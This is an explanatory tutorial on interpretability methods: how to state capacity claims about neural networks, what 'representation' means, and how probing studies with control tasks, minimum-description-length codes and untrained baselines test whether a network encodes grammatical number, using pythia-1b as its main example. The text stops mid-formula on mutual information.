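# How to establish which capacities a neural network's learned representations support

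## What a learned representation is, and what it means to say a network uses it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input (such as a photograph or a passage of text) into an output (such as a label or a prediction of the next word) through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for a given input is called that layer's activation.

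During training, an optimisation procedure sets the network's parameters. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. When training ends, the parameters stop changing. Running this frozen network on a new sentence produces new activations but leaves the parameters unchanged. The difference between changing parameters and changing activations matters because some capacities belong to the frozen network, and others only to the network together with its training procedure.

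A learned representation is, roughly, an activation that training has made to vary with something, such as the breed of a dog in a photograph or the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Researchers study these activations in the hope of explaining what a network can do. They disagree about how much an activation must do to count as a representation, and much of the disagreement is about what it means for a network to "use" one.

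### The keys to the cabinet

English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "The key to the cabinet" continues with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses this rule to test neural networks. In the plural sentence, "cabinet" is an agreement attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that has the opposite number from the subject. Making the verb agree with the most recent noun produces the wrong form in every sentence of this kind.

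Ordinary text rarely exposes such shortcuts. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time on text from Wikipedia. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor (a noun whose number differs from the subject's), the network's error rate rose to 46.4%. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence of how a network predicts a verb's number.

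In 2016, networks trained only to predict the next word did badly on the hard cases, but later ones do much better. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested pythia-1b, an openly available language model with about a billion parameters, on pairs of sentences like the two above. They counted a pair as correct only if the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "key", and the reverse after "keys". The fully trained model got 94.8% of the pairs right.

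To make a verb agree with its subject, a model has to detect the subject's number, retain it over the intervening words, and work out which noun goes with which verb. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) describes these steps for an earlier kind of network. Where in the model do these steps happen?

### Inside a transformer

Pythia-1b is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for every token position, 2,048 of them in this model. Interpretability researchers call that list the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that particular token, and each of the 16 layers then adds two updates to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the updates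 for a standard layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions. Each of several attention heads computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons. Both steps add to the stream without overwriting it, so after any layer the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far. Researchers can therefore examine what each component contributed.

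In "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb from the stream at the last position, where the token is "cabinet", a singular noun. The information that the subject is plural has to come from "keys", three positions back, and only attention can bring it. Yao and colleagues found that in the fully trained model, one head in layer 13 carries most of this information. Ten neurons at the subject's position strengthen the number signal, the head carries it to the last position, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb form. This account covers only the main route. A head in layer 15 carries a weaker signal of the same kind, and the researchers chose some of the neurons by hand.

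The head's output is a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a space of 256 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. To measure how far an activation h lies along a direction φ, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results: φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + … In pythia-1b, a single direction carries essentially all of the head's contribution to agreement. When Yao and colleagues replaced only the component along that direction with its value from the other sentence of the pair, the model's preference between the two verbs moved about 71% as far as changing the noun itself would have moved it. Replacing the other 255 dimensions did almost nothing.

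Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, describe much the same arrangement in another model, Gemma 2B. An attention head writes the subject's number along one direction. A later neuron takes a positive value when the subject is plural, which raises the probability of plural verb forms, and a negative value when the subject is singular, which raises the probability of singular forms.

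Grammatical number may be an unusually simple case. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts in general correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Their counterexamples include properties that a network spreads over several interacting groups of dimensions.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, here the direction in the head's output, from its content, here the fact that the subject is plural. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for blurring the two with the word "feature", which sometimes means a neuron or a direction inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction matters because evidence about what a network represents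 may not show which of its parts do the representing, and vice versa.

During Pythia-1b's training, the vehicle that carried the subject's number changed, while the content, the number itself, stayed the same as far as anyone can tell. Yao and colleagues examined saved copies of the model from different points in training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the model already handled agreement well, and two heads in layer 15 carried the number signal. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important one, though the model's behaviour had barely changed. A claim about which component carries number is therefore about one particular frozen copy of the network.

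A representation's content is harder to identify than its vehicle. The ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns about as they do to words that aren't nouns, so "plural" describes their content better than "number" does. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) found components in the early layers of a language model that detect a noun's number and feed later components that promote a verb's number. The later components become active on anything that predicts a particular verb form, so it's natural to say their content concerns the coming verb, even though the noun activated them. Philosophers have long asked what gives a state one content rather than a closely related one, and they have no agreed answer.

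Williams and colleagues note that people in machine learning often use "representation" more loosely, for any intermediate activation, whether or not it has a clear content, but they reserve the word for states whose function is to encode information and so to drive behaviour. Either usage is harmless as long as the writer states how much they are claiming.

### Three senses of "represents"

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, doubt that they could all agree on a single definition of "representation". In *Use and usability*, they instead sort existing uses of the term into three senses. One of their examples, the retina, helps to distinguish the three.

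In the first sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The state only has to depend statistically on the thing, and not by accident. The signals leaving the retina vary with the object in view, so the retina represents object identity. This standard is easy to meet, since by it your heart rate represents how excited you are. But it lets researchers study how much information a layer keeps, or how the layer arranges that information, without first settling a philosophical argument.

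The first sense doesn't account for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses will reach to the left of a cup, and we want to say that their visual system has misrepresented where the cup is, yet its states carry just as much information about the cup as before. The first sense also doesn't single out one content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about edges in the image, object boundaries and textures, so in this sense it represents all of them. Finally, processing can preserve or lose information about the input but never add to it, so the first sense makes it puzzling that the brain needs visual stages after the retina.

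The second sense removes that puzzle. In this sense, a representation is information that bears on the system's goals, in a format that some later process could exploit. Researchers usually test the format with a linear decoder, a predictor that does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations. Such a decoder cannot extract object identity from the retina's output, but it can extract properties of objects from the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area. The stages in between have turned information that was already present into a form that a linear decoder can use.

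Whether a representation is usable depends on what reads it. A person's brain has the complex machinery needed to recover objects from that person's retinal signals, so the retina's format is usable to that brain, much as an encrypted file is usable to someone who has the key. A claim that a state is "usable" is therefore incomplete unless it says which reader can use it.

Specifying a task and a decoder lets us say when a representation is mistaken. People often see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose a brain area responds to the outlet just as it does to a face. In the first sense, the area simply represents "face or outlet". In the second sense, its response to the outlet is an error if its task is to find other people. The second sense can thus explain how a system might do what it does and which errors to expect. Its weakness is that the investigator chooses the task and the decoder,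 and a state that passes the test may still have no effect on anything.

In the third sense, a state represents something only if later processing or behaviour depends on that state. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons may carry information about motion, but only those whose alteration changes the judgement represent motion in this sense. The retina's signals fail the linear test of usable format, yet the rest of the visual system plainly uses them. Baker and colleagues concede that the boundary gets fuzzy when one considers the reader a system really has. They also say that a state can meet a later sense without meeting the earlier ones, and the retina seems to me a good reason to believe them.

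The third sense lets us explain how a system actually works, including why it went wrong on a given occasion. It also allows for a representation to be misused. With the prism glasses, the information about the cup is intact, but the reaching movement uses it incorrectly. But causal effects are hard to establish in a brain, and a proven effect may not settle what a state represents. Scientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but they still argue over whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving object". The third sense also leaves out states that matter only later. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound cannot yet do anything with it, but the stored phrase may become useful once they learn the language.

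For Baker and colleagues, the user of a representation is whatever process takes up the state in carrying out the task, so use doesn't require a little person inside the machine who consults the representations. In pythia-1b, the neurons that respond to the layer-13 head's output are users in this sense. A state can also be used without immediately affecting the output, since it may affect only a memory that the system never draws on.

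Baker and colleagues say they are not ranking the three senses, which serve different research projects. The agreement example supports this. At the last position of "The keys to the cabinet", the stream begins with the embedding of "cabinet", and so carries information about a singular noun. That information doesn't help with this verb, and a model that relied on it would write "is". Explaining why pythia-1b prefers "are" requires knowing whether its later processing depends on the singular or the plural information, and only the third sense covers that. An engineer who wants to retrain a network for a new task needs only that the network hold the right information in a usable format, whatever the original network did with it.

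### From probes to causal tests

Researchers were looking inside networks well before anyone laid out these distinctions. Barez and colleagues trace the practice to the 1980s and early 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks learn to spread concepts over many units and Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. In much of the later work, researchers inspected neurons one at a time.

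Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a more systematic method. They attached a small linear predictor, called a probe, to each layer and trained it to name the class of the input image without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. No layer can add information about the image, so the later layers must have put it in a format that a linear predictor could use more easily. The paper illustrates the difference with a picture of a lion beside the same kind of data printed as raw computer code. The code may hold more information, but only the picture would warn a person in time. This is the second sense of representation, which Baker and colleagues numbered ten years later.

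In one experiment, the random layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore need not reflect anything the network has learned.

Probing studies multiplied between 2016 and 2019, and so did doubts about them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates the main doubt with an analogy. If block letters spelling a word were thrown into a pond, a sufficiently powerful instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, let alone understands it. The pond does represent the word in the first, weaker sense, so the analogy counts only against claims that a network represents something in a stronger sense.

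For the stronger claim, Millière and Buckner use a standard idea from the philosophy of causation, that one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Experimenters can rarely intervene this way in a brain, but when they have a network's parameters, they can set any activation to any value and rerun the rest of the computation. Research on subject-verb agreement has also moved toward intervention. Giulianelli and colleagues used probes in 2018, and Yao and colleagues later intervened on single neurons and directions to trace the path from "keys" to "are".

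## Stating the capacity claim before testing it

Suppose a researcher sees that pythia-1b gets 94.8% of the agreement pairs right and writes, "The network understands grammatical number." No experiment can confirm or refute that claim as it stands, because it leaves open how often the network can fail and still count as understanding number, whether it must handle phrases harder than "The keys to the cabinet", and whether understanding number includes learning the agreement rule of an unfamiliar language.

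### Capacities and track records

A capacity is what philosophers call a disposition, a property that depends on what would happen under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile, for example, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, the claim that a network can make verbs agree with their subjects is about what it would do over a range of sentences, most of which nobody will ever give it. Its past successes are evidence for that claim but can be misleading.

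Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any answer that a language model gives, so if one success were enough to establish a capability, UNIFORM would be capable of almost anything. A single failure doesn't establish that a model lacks a capability either. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a failure can have other causes, such as ambiguous wording, random variation in the model's output or a fault in the software that reads the answers. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share similar conditions.

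Even a long run of successes may not come from the capacity being tested. If someone tells a chatbot to answer "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct but the chatbot hasn't added anything. Harding and Sharadin also cite the language model BERT, which scored well on standard tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. The nouns-only network of Linzen and colleagues had a similar weakness.

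According to Harding and Sharadin, a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't want the account to depend on whether a model is an agent. They reject a looser definition that they think most practitioners use, on which a model can do something if it does so reliably under some conditions. On that definition, a person who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries would count as able to detect forgeries, because they would sort that collection perfectly.

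### Rewriting "the network understands grammatical number"

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) asks that a capacity claim specify its bearer, time, task family, admissible inputs and resources. For a claim about a learned representation, it also helps to specify the representation's content and the level of success.

The bearer is the exact system credited with the capacity. Harding and Sharadin point out that, strictly speaking, a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Conversation also requires a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a procedure for choosing the next token from the scores. Commercial products may add hidden instructions, content filters and other programs. Harding and Sharadin count only the function as the model and treat the rest as background conditions, though they regard this choice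 as largely a convention. The function is nearly enough for the agreement test, because the researcher only compares its scores for "is" and "are". The claim therefore replaces "the network" with "pythia-1b, with its parameters frozen".

The claim has to name a checkpoint, here the one from step 143,000, because different heads carried number at different points in training. It also has to say when in a session the capacity is available, since a network may be able to use something from its prompt only while the prompt is present.

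The task family is the range of cases that the claim covers. "Grammatical number" could include pronouns, questions and the choice between "this" and "these", but the agreement pairs support only a claim about phrases like "The key to the cabinet". Within that range, the most useful cases are those where a suspected shortcut would fail. For example, agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong verb after "The keys to the cabinet". Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can show more clearly than a benchmark score which algorithm a network is using.

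A network may do better on a problem when it is presented in one way than in another. For example, a researcher can present the sum of 23 and 34 as a question, an equation or a story about apples. For agreement, the input could be the beginning of a sentence or a question about which of two sentences is better English. The claim here will be about beginnings of sentences.

Resources include computing time, worked examples in the prompt and outside tools. Wu distinguishes whether an outside resource supplies a finished representation, preserves one that the model produced, or carries out part of the inference. A file where a model stores its own notes only preserves them, whereas an attached grammar checker could work out the agreement itself. In the pairs test, the network has neither a notes file nor a grammar checker, and it gets one pass through its layers.

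*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines levels of success with two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a problem within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible, and above a higher value δ, it is reliable. Between the two, the model solves the problem on some attempts but not others. The definition of success matters as much as the threshold. A network that always preferred "is" would be right on half of the individual phrases but on none of the pairs, and one that chose at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right. A researcher who requires, say, 90% of pairs to be right should set that figure before seeing the results, because a threshold set afterwards can always be chosen so that the network passes.

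That leaves the content, and "number" is ambiguous. A state at the last position might stand for the number of the subject, the number of the nearest noun or the form of the coming verb. "The keys to the cabinet" separates the subject from the nearest noun. It doesn't separate the subject's number from the verb's form, since in these pairs the two always go together, so a researcher who wants to claim one and not the other needs further sentences. With that caution, the claim reads:

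> Given an English phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", the step-143,000 checkpoint of pythia-1b, with its parameters frozen, carries the subject's number to the last position and uses it to give the agreeing form of "be" a higher probability than the non-agreeing form. It does this in one forward pass, without examples in the prompt, for at least 90% of singular–plural pairs.

This sentence is clumsy, but every part of it could turn out to be false. It no longer uses the word "understands", and anyone who wants to restore that word would need to explain what it adds to the claim.

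### Information, use and possible error

The behavioural part of the claim is easy to check by running the network. The words "carries" and "uses" refer to the network's internal states, and *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) offers criteria for claims about such states.

Harding begins by cutting the system in two. The upstream part, or encoder, turns an input s into an activation h(s). The downstream part, or decoder, turns h(s) into the output:

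h(s) = Enc(s), and output = Dec(h(s))

In a transformer, h(s) might be the residual stream at one position after a certain layer, with the layers below as the encoder and those above as the decoder. For pythia-1b, a natural choice is the stream at "cabinet" just after layer 13, by which point the most important head has added the subject's number. This activation may not contain all the number information, because the head in layer 15 carries a weaker number signal that need not pass through it. Using the streams at every position as h(s) would solve that problem, but would make the claim about where the information is less specific.

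The system also has a task, which Harding treats as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. She then proposes that the activations represent a property of the inputs if they meet three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property wrongly for some input.

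The information criterion applies to the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs. Nobody can tell from a single list of 2,048 activations whether a subject is singular or plural until they know how such lists differ between the two.

The use criterion requires a particular kind of effect. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99%. If an experimenter tries to remove the information about number and the model then splits its probability evenly between "is" and "are", that is evidence that the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was", the experimenter probably changed something other than number. A researcher should therefore write down the expected effect along with the claim.

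The misrepresentation criterion exists because people want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model has states that represent parts of speech and can represent the wrong one. A model with no information about parts of speech could make the same mistake without misrepresenting anything. Harding's test for the difference is to correct the suspect state and see whether the output improves.

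Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and declines to call them necessary and sufficient conditions. Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept the criteria but fill in the details differently. Some theories emphasise the process that produces a state, and others the process that consumes it. Philosophers also disagree about whether a state misrepresents when the system is working properly but its surroundings have changed. Strict conditions would mean taking sides in these disputes. In a footnote, however, Harding says experimenters can treat the criteria as crudely necessary and sufficient in a wide range of settings. That seems reasonable for subject-verb agreement, where the task is clear and nobody disputes which verb form is correct.

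### What one achievement leaves open

Meeting all three criteria would show that pythia-1b represents the subject's number for this task. It wouldn't show that the network could learn a new kind of agreement, or keep what it had learned. Wu sets out these further steps in a five-row table, given below in slightly plainer words.

| What a researcher has established | What this warrants | What needs further support |
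|---|---|---|
| **Tracking:** a state follows its target across different presentations and affects later processing | Recognising the target, and treating it as the same thing, across those variations | Acquiring new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| **Application:** the system has a working criterion or procedure, and the researcher knows when it gives correct results | Classification and inference wherever those conditions hold, including untested cases | Discovering or reconstructing the criterion or procedure |
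| **Acquisition from a specification:** the system repeatedly takes up new targets from complete descriptions | Acquiring and applying new targets when someone supplies the description | Acquiring them from examples or observations alone |
| **Acquisition from observations:** the system repeatedly works out new targets from observations that identify them | Learning from observations within the range of targets that the evidence covers | Choosing informative observations and conducting its own inquiry |
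| **Retention and reuse:** the system keeps and reuses what it acquired across stated interruptions or contexts | Keeping and reusing it under those conditions | Longer or broader accumulation |

An invented language can illustrate the difference between the acquisition and retention rows. Suppose its verbs end in "-ka" when the subject is plural. A network that follows this rule after reading it in the prompt has acquired it from a specification. A network that infers the rule from a dozen example sentences has acquired it from examples, even if both networks then produce identical verbs. Neither result shows retention, which would require the network to apply the rule in a new session without the prompt.

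The evidence on pythia-1b supports claims of tracking and some application, over a narrow range of English phrases. Training did produce a new representation of grammatical number, but that achievement should be credited to the training process together with its data. Further tests on English verbs won't show whether the frozen copy of the model could learn the "-ka" rule from examples.

Wu's paper is a single-author preprint from 2026, but its distinctions are supported by short proofs and small examples that anyone can check by hand. One example is a system that reads maps perfectly but cannot draw one. The idea also has precedents. In 2019, for instance, François Chollet distinguished skill from efficiency at acquiring skill. The five rows aren't ranks, since one system may keep a map for years without being able to make one, while another may make good maps and lose them at once. An entry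 in the last column also doesn't mean that the system lacks the capacity.

The proofs show that one capacity doesn't logically guarantee another, but not how often the two occur together in real networks. Wu accepts that success in application might make a capacity to learn more probable, and that knowing a network's mechanism could justify crediting it with more than anyone has tested. The table is most useful for checking wording. "The model learned the concept" fits at least three of its rows, so a reader can't tell which one the writer has evidence for.

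### When to excuse a failure

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence from performance. In a formulation associated with the psychologist Chaz Firestone, competence is the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance is the behaviour in which the system exercises that capacity. A system can have either without the other, as when a student who knows the material fails an exam because of nerves, or one who doesn't know it passes by cheating.

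Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge", which some people would reserve for humans. They complain that people apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models almost entirely to explain away good results, and argue that researchers often overlook causes of failure other than a lack of competence.

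In one experiment on agreement, Hu and Frank asked language models which sentence was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, and this often produced better results. A model may be sensitive to agreement and still fail to answer a question about grammar, because answering the question is an extra demand.

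Comparing systems under unequal conditions can also mislead. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on grammatical agreement across nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models matched or outperformed the people. In other cases, the system needs more computation. One experimental model repeats its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. On a question about whether jars or glow sticks were too big, it gave the wrong answer after a few repetitions and the right one after more.

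These are good reasons to excuse some failures, but "ideal conditions" can be stretched to excuse any failure, and the debate about analogies shows how hard it is to know where to stop. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter-string puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models do badly. But people solving the puzzle also have to track how many steps to take through the alphabet, as Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge. Someone could fairly argue that a reasoner who struggles when the letters are reordered isn't very good at analogies.

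Millière and Rathkopf limit which demands can excuse a failure. A demand has to make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the capacity in question. The cause of the failure should also lie in parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. This last condition is the most useful because researchers can look for that cause inside the network, but few excuses for failure include such evidence.

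Writing the claim out first prevents much of the argument over what the results show. Lampinen's result supports a claim about models given a few examples in the prompt, and the earlier result still holds for models given none. Pythia-1b's errors on 5.2% of the agreement pairs count against the claim because they occurred under the conditions it specifies, but they don't bring accuracy below 90%. A researcher who thinks a competing mechanism caused those errors is making a new claim, and could test it by finding the mechanism, switching it off and rerunning the same pairs.

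## Testing whether the information is present

The claim about pythia-1b is that the model carries the subject's number to the last position and uses it there. Probing tests whether the model carries the number. A researcher records activations on many phrases, trains a probe to predict the subject's number from those activations alone, and scores the probe on new phrases.

A high score shows that this kind of probe can recover number from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The score may also reflect the probe's own learning, clues already plain in the input, or another property that correlates with number. Researchers have developed controls for each of these possibilities.

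### Designing the study

The researcher needs a property to test for and a set of inputs labelled for it. If the property is the number of the subject, the obvious inputs are phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", where the two nouns differ in number. On those phrases alone, a probe could score perfectly by reading the number of "cabinet" and giving the opposite answer. The researcher can prevent this by adding phrases whose nouns agree, such as "The key to the cabinet", and using all four combinations of singular and plural equally often, so that the nearest noun gives no clue to the subject's number.

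The researcher also has to choose which token positions and layers to probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studies why language models miscount the letters in a word. It looks for the correct count in individual tokens, at the last token of the word, and at the last token of the whole prompt. A good score at the end of the word means that the activation there contains some information about its spelling. A good score at the end of the prompt means that the count is available where the model produces its answer. For agreement, the claim is about the activation at "cabinet". A probe at "keys" would show very little, since "key" and "keys" have different embeddings to begin with.

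Researchers usually fit a separate probe after each layer. If the head in layer 13 brings most of the number signal to "cabinet", probe scores at that word should be higher after layer 13 than before it. A nearly perfect score after layer 5 would suggest that the signal also reaches the word by another route.

The researcher then divides the phrases into a training set and a test set. A random split is rarely good enough, because if "keys" is in both sets, a probe can simply memorise that it is plural. Datta and colleagues split their data by word, with 70% of the words for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The tuning set is needed because researchers try many layers and settings, and choosing among them by test score would inflate that score. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to prevent a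 different kind of overlap between the sets. They probed language models at successive points in a written chain of reasoning, where activations from the same chain closely resemble one another, so they kept all the activations for each question in the same set.

For a property with two values, the usual linear probe is

P(plural | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The function σ turns the total, w·h + b, into a probability. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability of a plural is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log P(correct label). If the property has more than two values, each value gets its own list of weights, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities that sum to one. A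 nonlinear probe has one or more layers of neurons between the activation and the answer.

The weights w define a direction, but this isn't necessarily the direction along which the network stores number. Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they don't generally point from the average activation of one class to that of the other. A good score shows that the information is in the activation, but doesn't identify what in the activation carries it.

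Accuracy is a fair score when the classes are equally common. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data for one model, only 17% of the activations belonged to the class of interest, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time. They reported the AUROC instead, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member. An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe ranks no better than chance.

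### When the probe learns the task

Suppose the number probe scores 97%. The activations may have contained the answer in a readable form, or they may have contained only the words, and the probe learned to compute the answer from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using English sentences that linguists had labelled with 45 tags. For comparison, it used a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these random tags from English text, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.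 Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, one layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it also learned most of the random ones, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its layer to ten neurons barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by switching off random neurons during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so choosing a simple probe isn't enough to keep it from learning random tags.

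Parts of speech are an easy case, because the linear probe predicts them about as accurately as a nonlinear one. But when Hewitt and Liang probed for the word that each word depends on grammatically, a simple probe (bilinear, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) was right 89.0% of the time and a nonlinear one 92.3%. The nonlinear probe's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random task. Some of the information about sentence structure may be in a form that only a nonlinear probe can extract, but a probe powerful enough to extract it can also learn much of the task itself.

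Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asking why a good probe should be bad at memorising when knowing a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared ordinary probes with a method that extracts the property by prompting the language model. Prompting scored as the least selective method, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that the network cannot contribute to learning the control labels because those labels are random.

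Datta and colleagues used no control task, reasoning that their split by word already prevented memorisation. That seems right, and the two safeguards can't easily be combined, since nobody can predict a random tag for a word that never appeared in training. But a split by word doesn't stop a probe from learning a general rule. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn to count letters from activations that contained only the spelling. For the number probe, a sensible compromise is to keep "key" and "keys" on the same side of the split and use a linear probe.

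### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a predictor that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability one half takes one bit and a label with probability one takes none.

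Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the cost has to cover the probe as well. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any predictor. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

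where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A pattern that the probe can pick up from a few examples gives a short code. Labels that it has to memorise one word at a time give a long one.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo's embeddings, which don't depend on context. A word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. The probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so judging by accuracy, the embeddings seem to encode the random tags better. But the code was 173,000 bits long for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. At ELMo's first layer above the embeddings, the codes were 96,000 and 515,000 bits long. Across ten probe designs on the embeddings, the random tags had higher accuracy than the real ones in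 eight, but never a shorter code.

A second version of the method penalizes the probe's weights directly and removes neurons that don't help enough to justify the penalty. It left between 33 and 75 neurons in each hidden layer for the real tags, and between 137 and 481 for the random ones. Researchers still have to choose a kind of probe, but the result depends much less on the probe's size.

### What an untrained network provides

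Probes can do well on networks that have learned nothing, as Alain and Bengio found when they probed random layers using handwritten digits. The same network with random parameters is therefore a natural comparison for any probing result.

Voita and Titov made such a copy of ELMo, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything above them. A probe for parts of speech scored 97.8% on the trained network's first layer and 95.7% on the random one, so most of the accuracy required no learning above the embeddings. Code length separated the networks more clearly, at 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one. The gap was wider for constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, where the code took 1,149,000 bits from the embeddings, 1,081,000 from the random layer and 570,000 from the trained layer. Randomly mixing in the surrounding words hardly helped to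 identify phrases, whereas the trained layer halved the code length compared with the embeddings.

Hewitt and Liang found an even closer match in accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network. Selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Words were harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that did equally well there was probably relying on something other than word identity.

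A copy of pythia-1b with random weights would show how much of the number probe's score comes from the architecture alone. Its attention would still mix some information about "keys" into the activation at "cabinet", where a probe may be able to find it.

### Information that the input already contained

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the question of whether activations contain a linguistic property has a trivial answer. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

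I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

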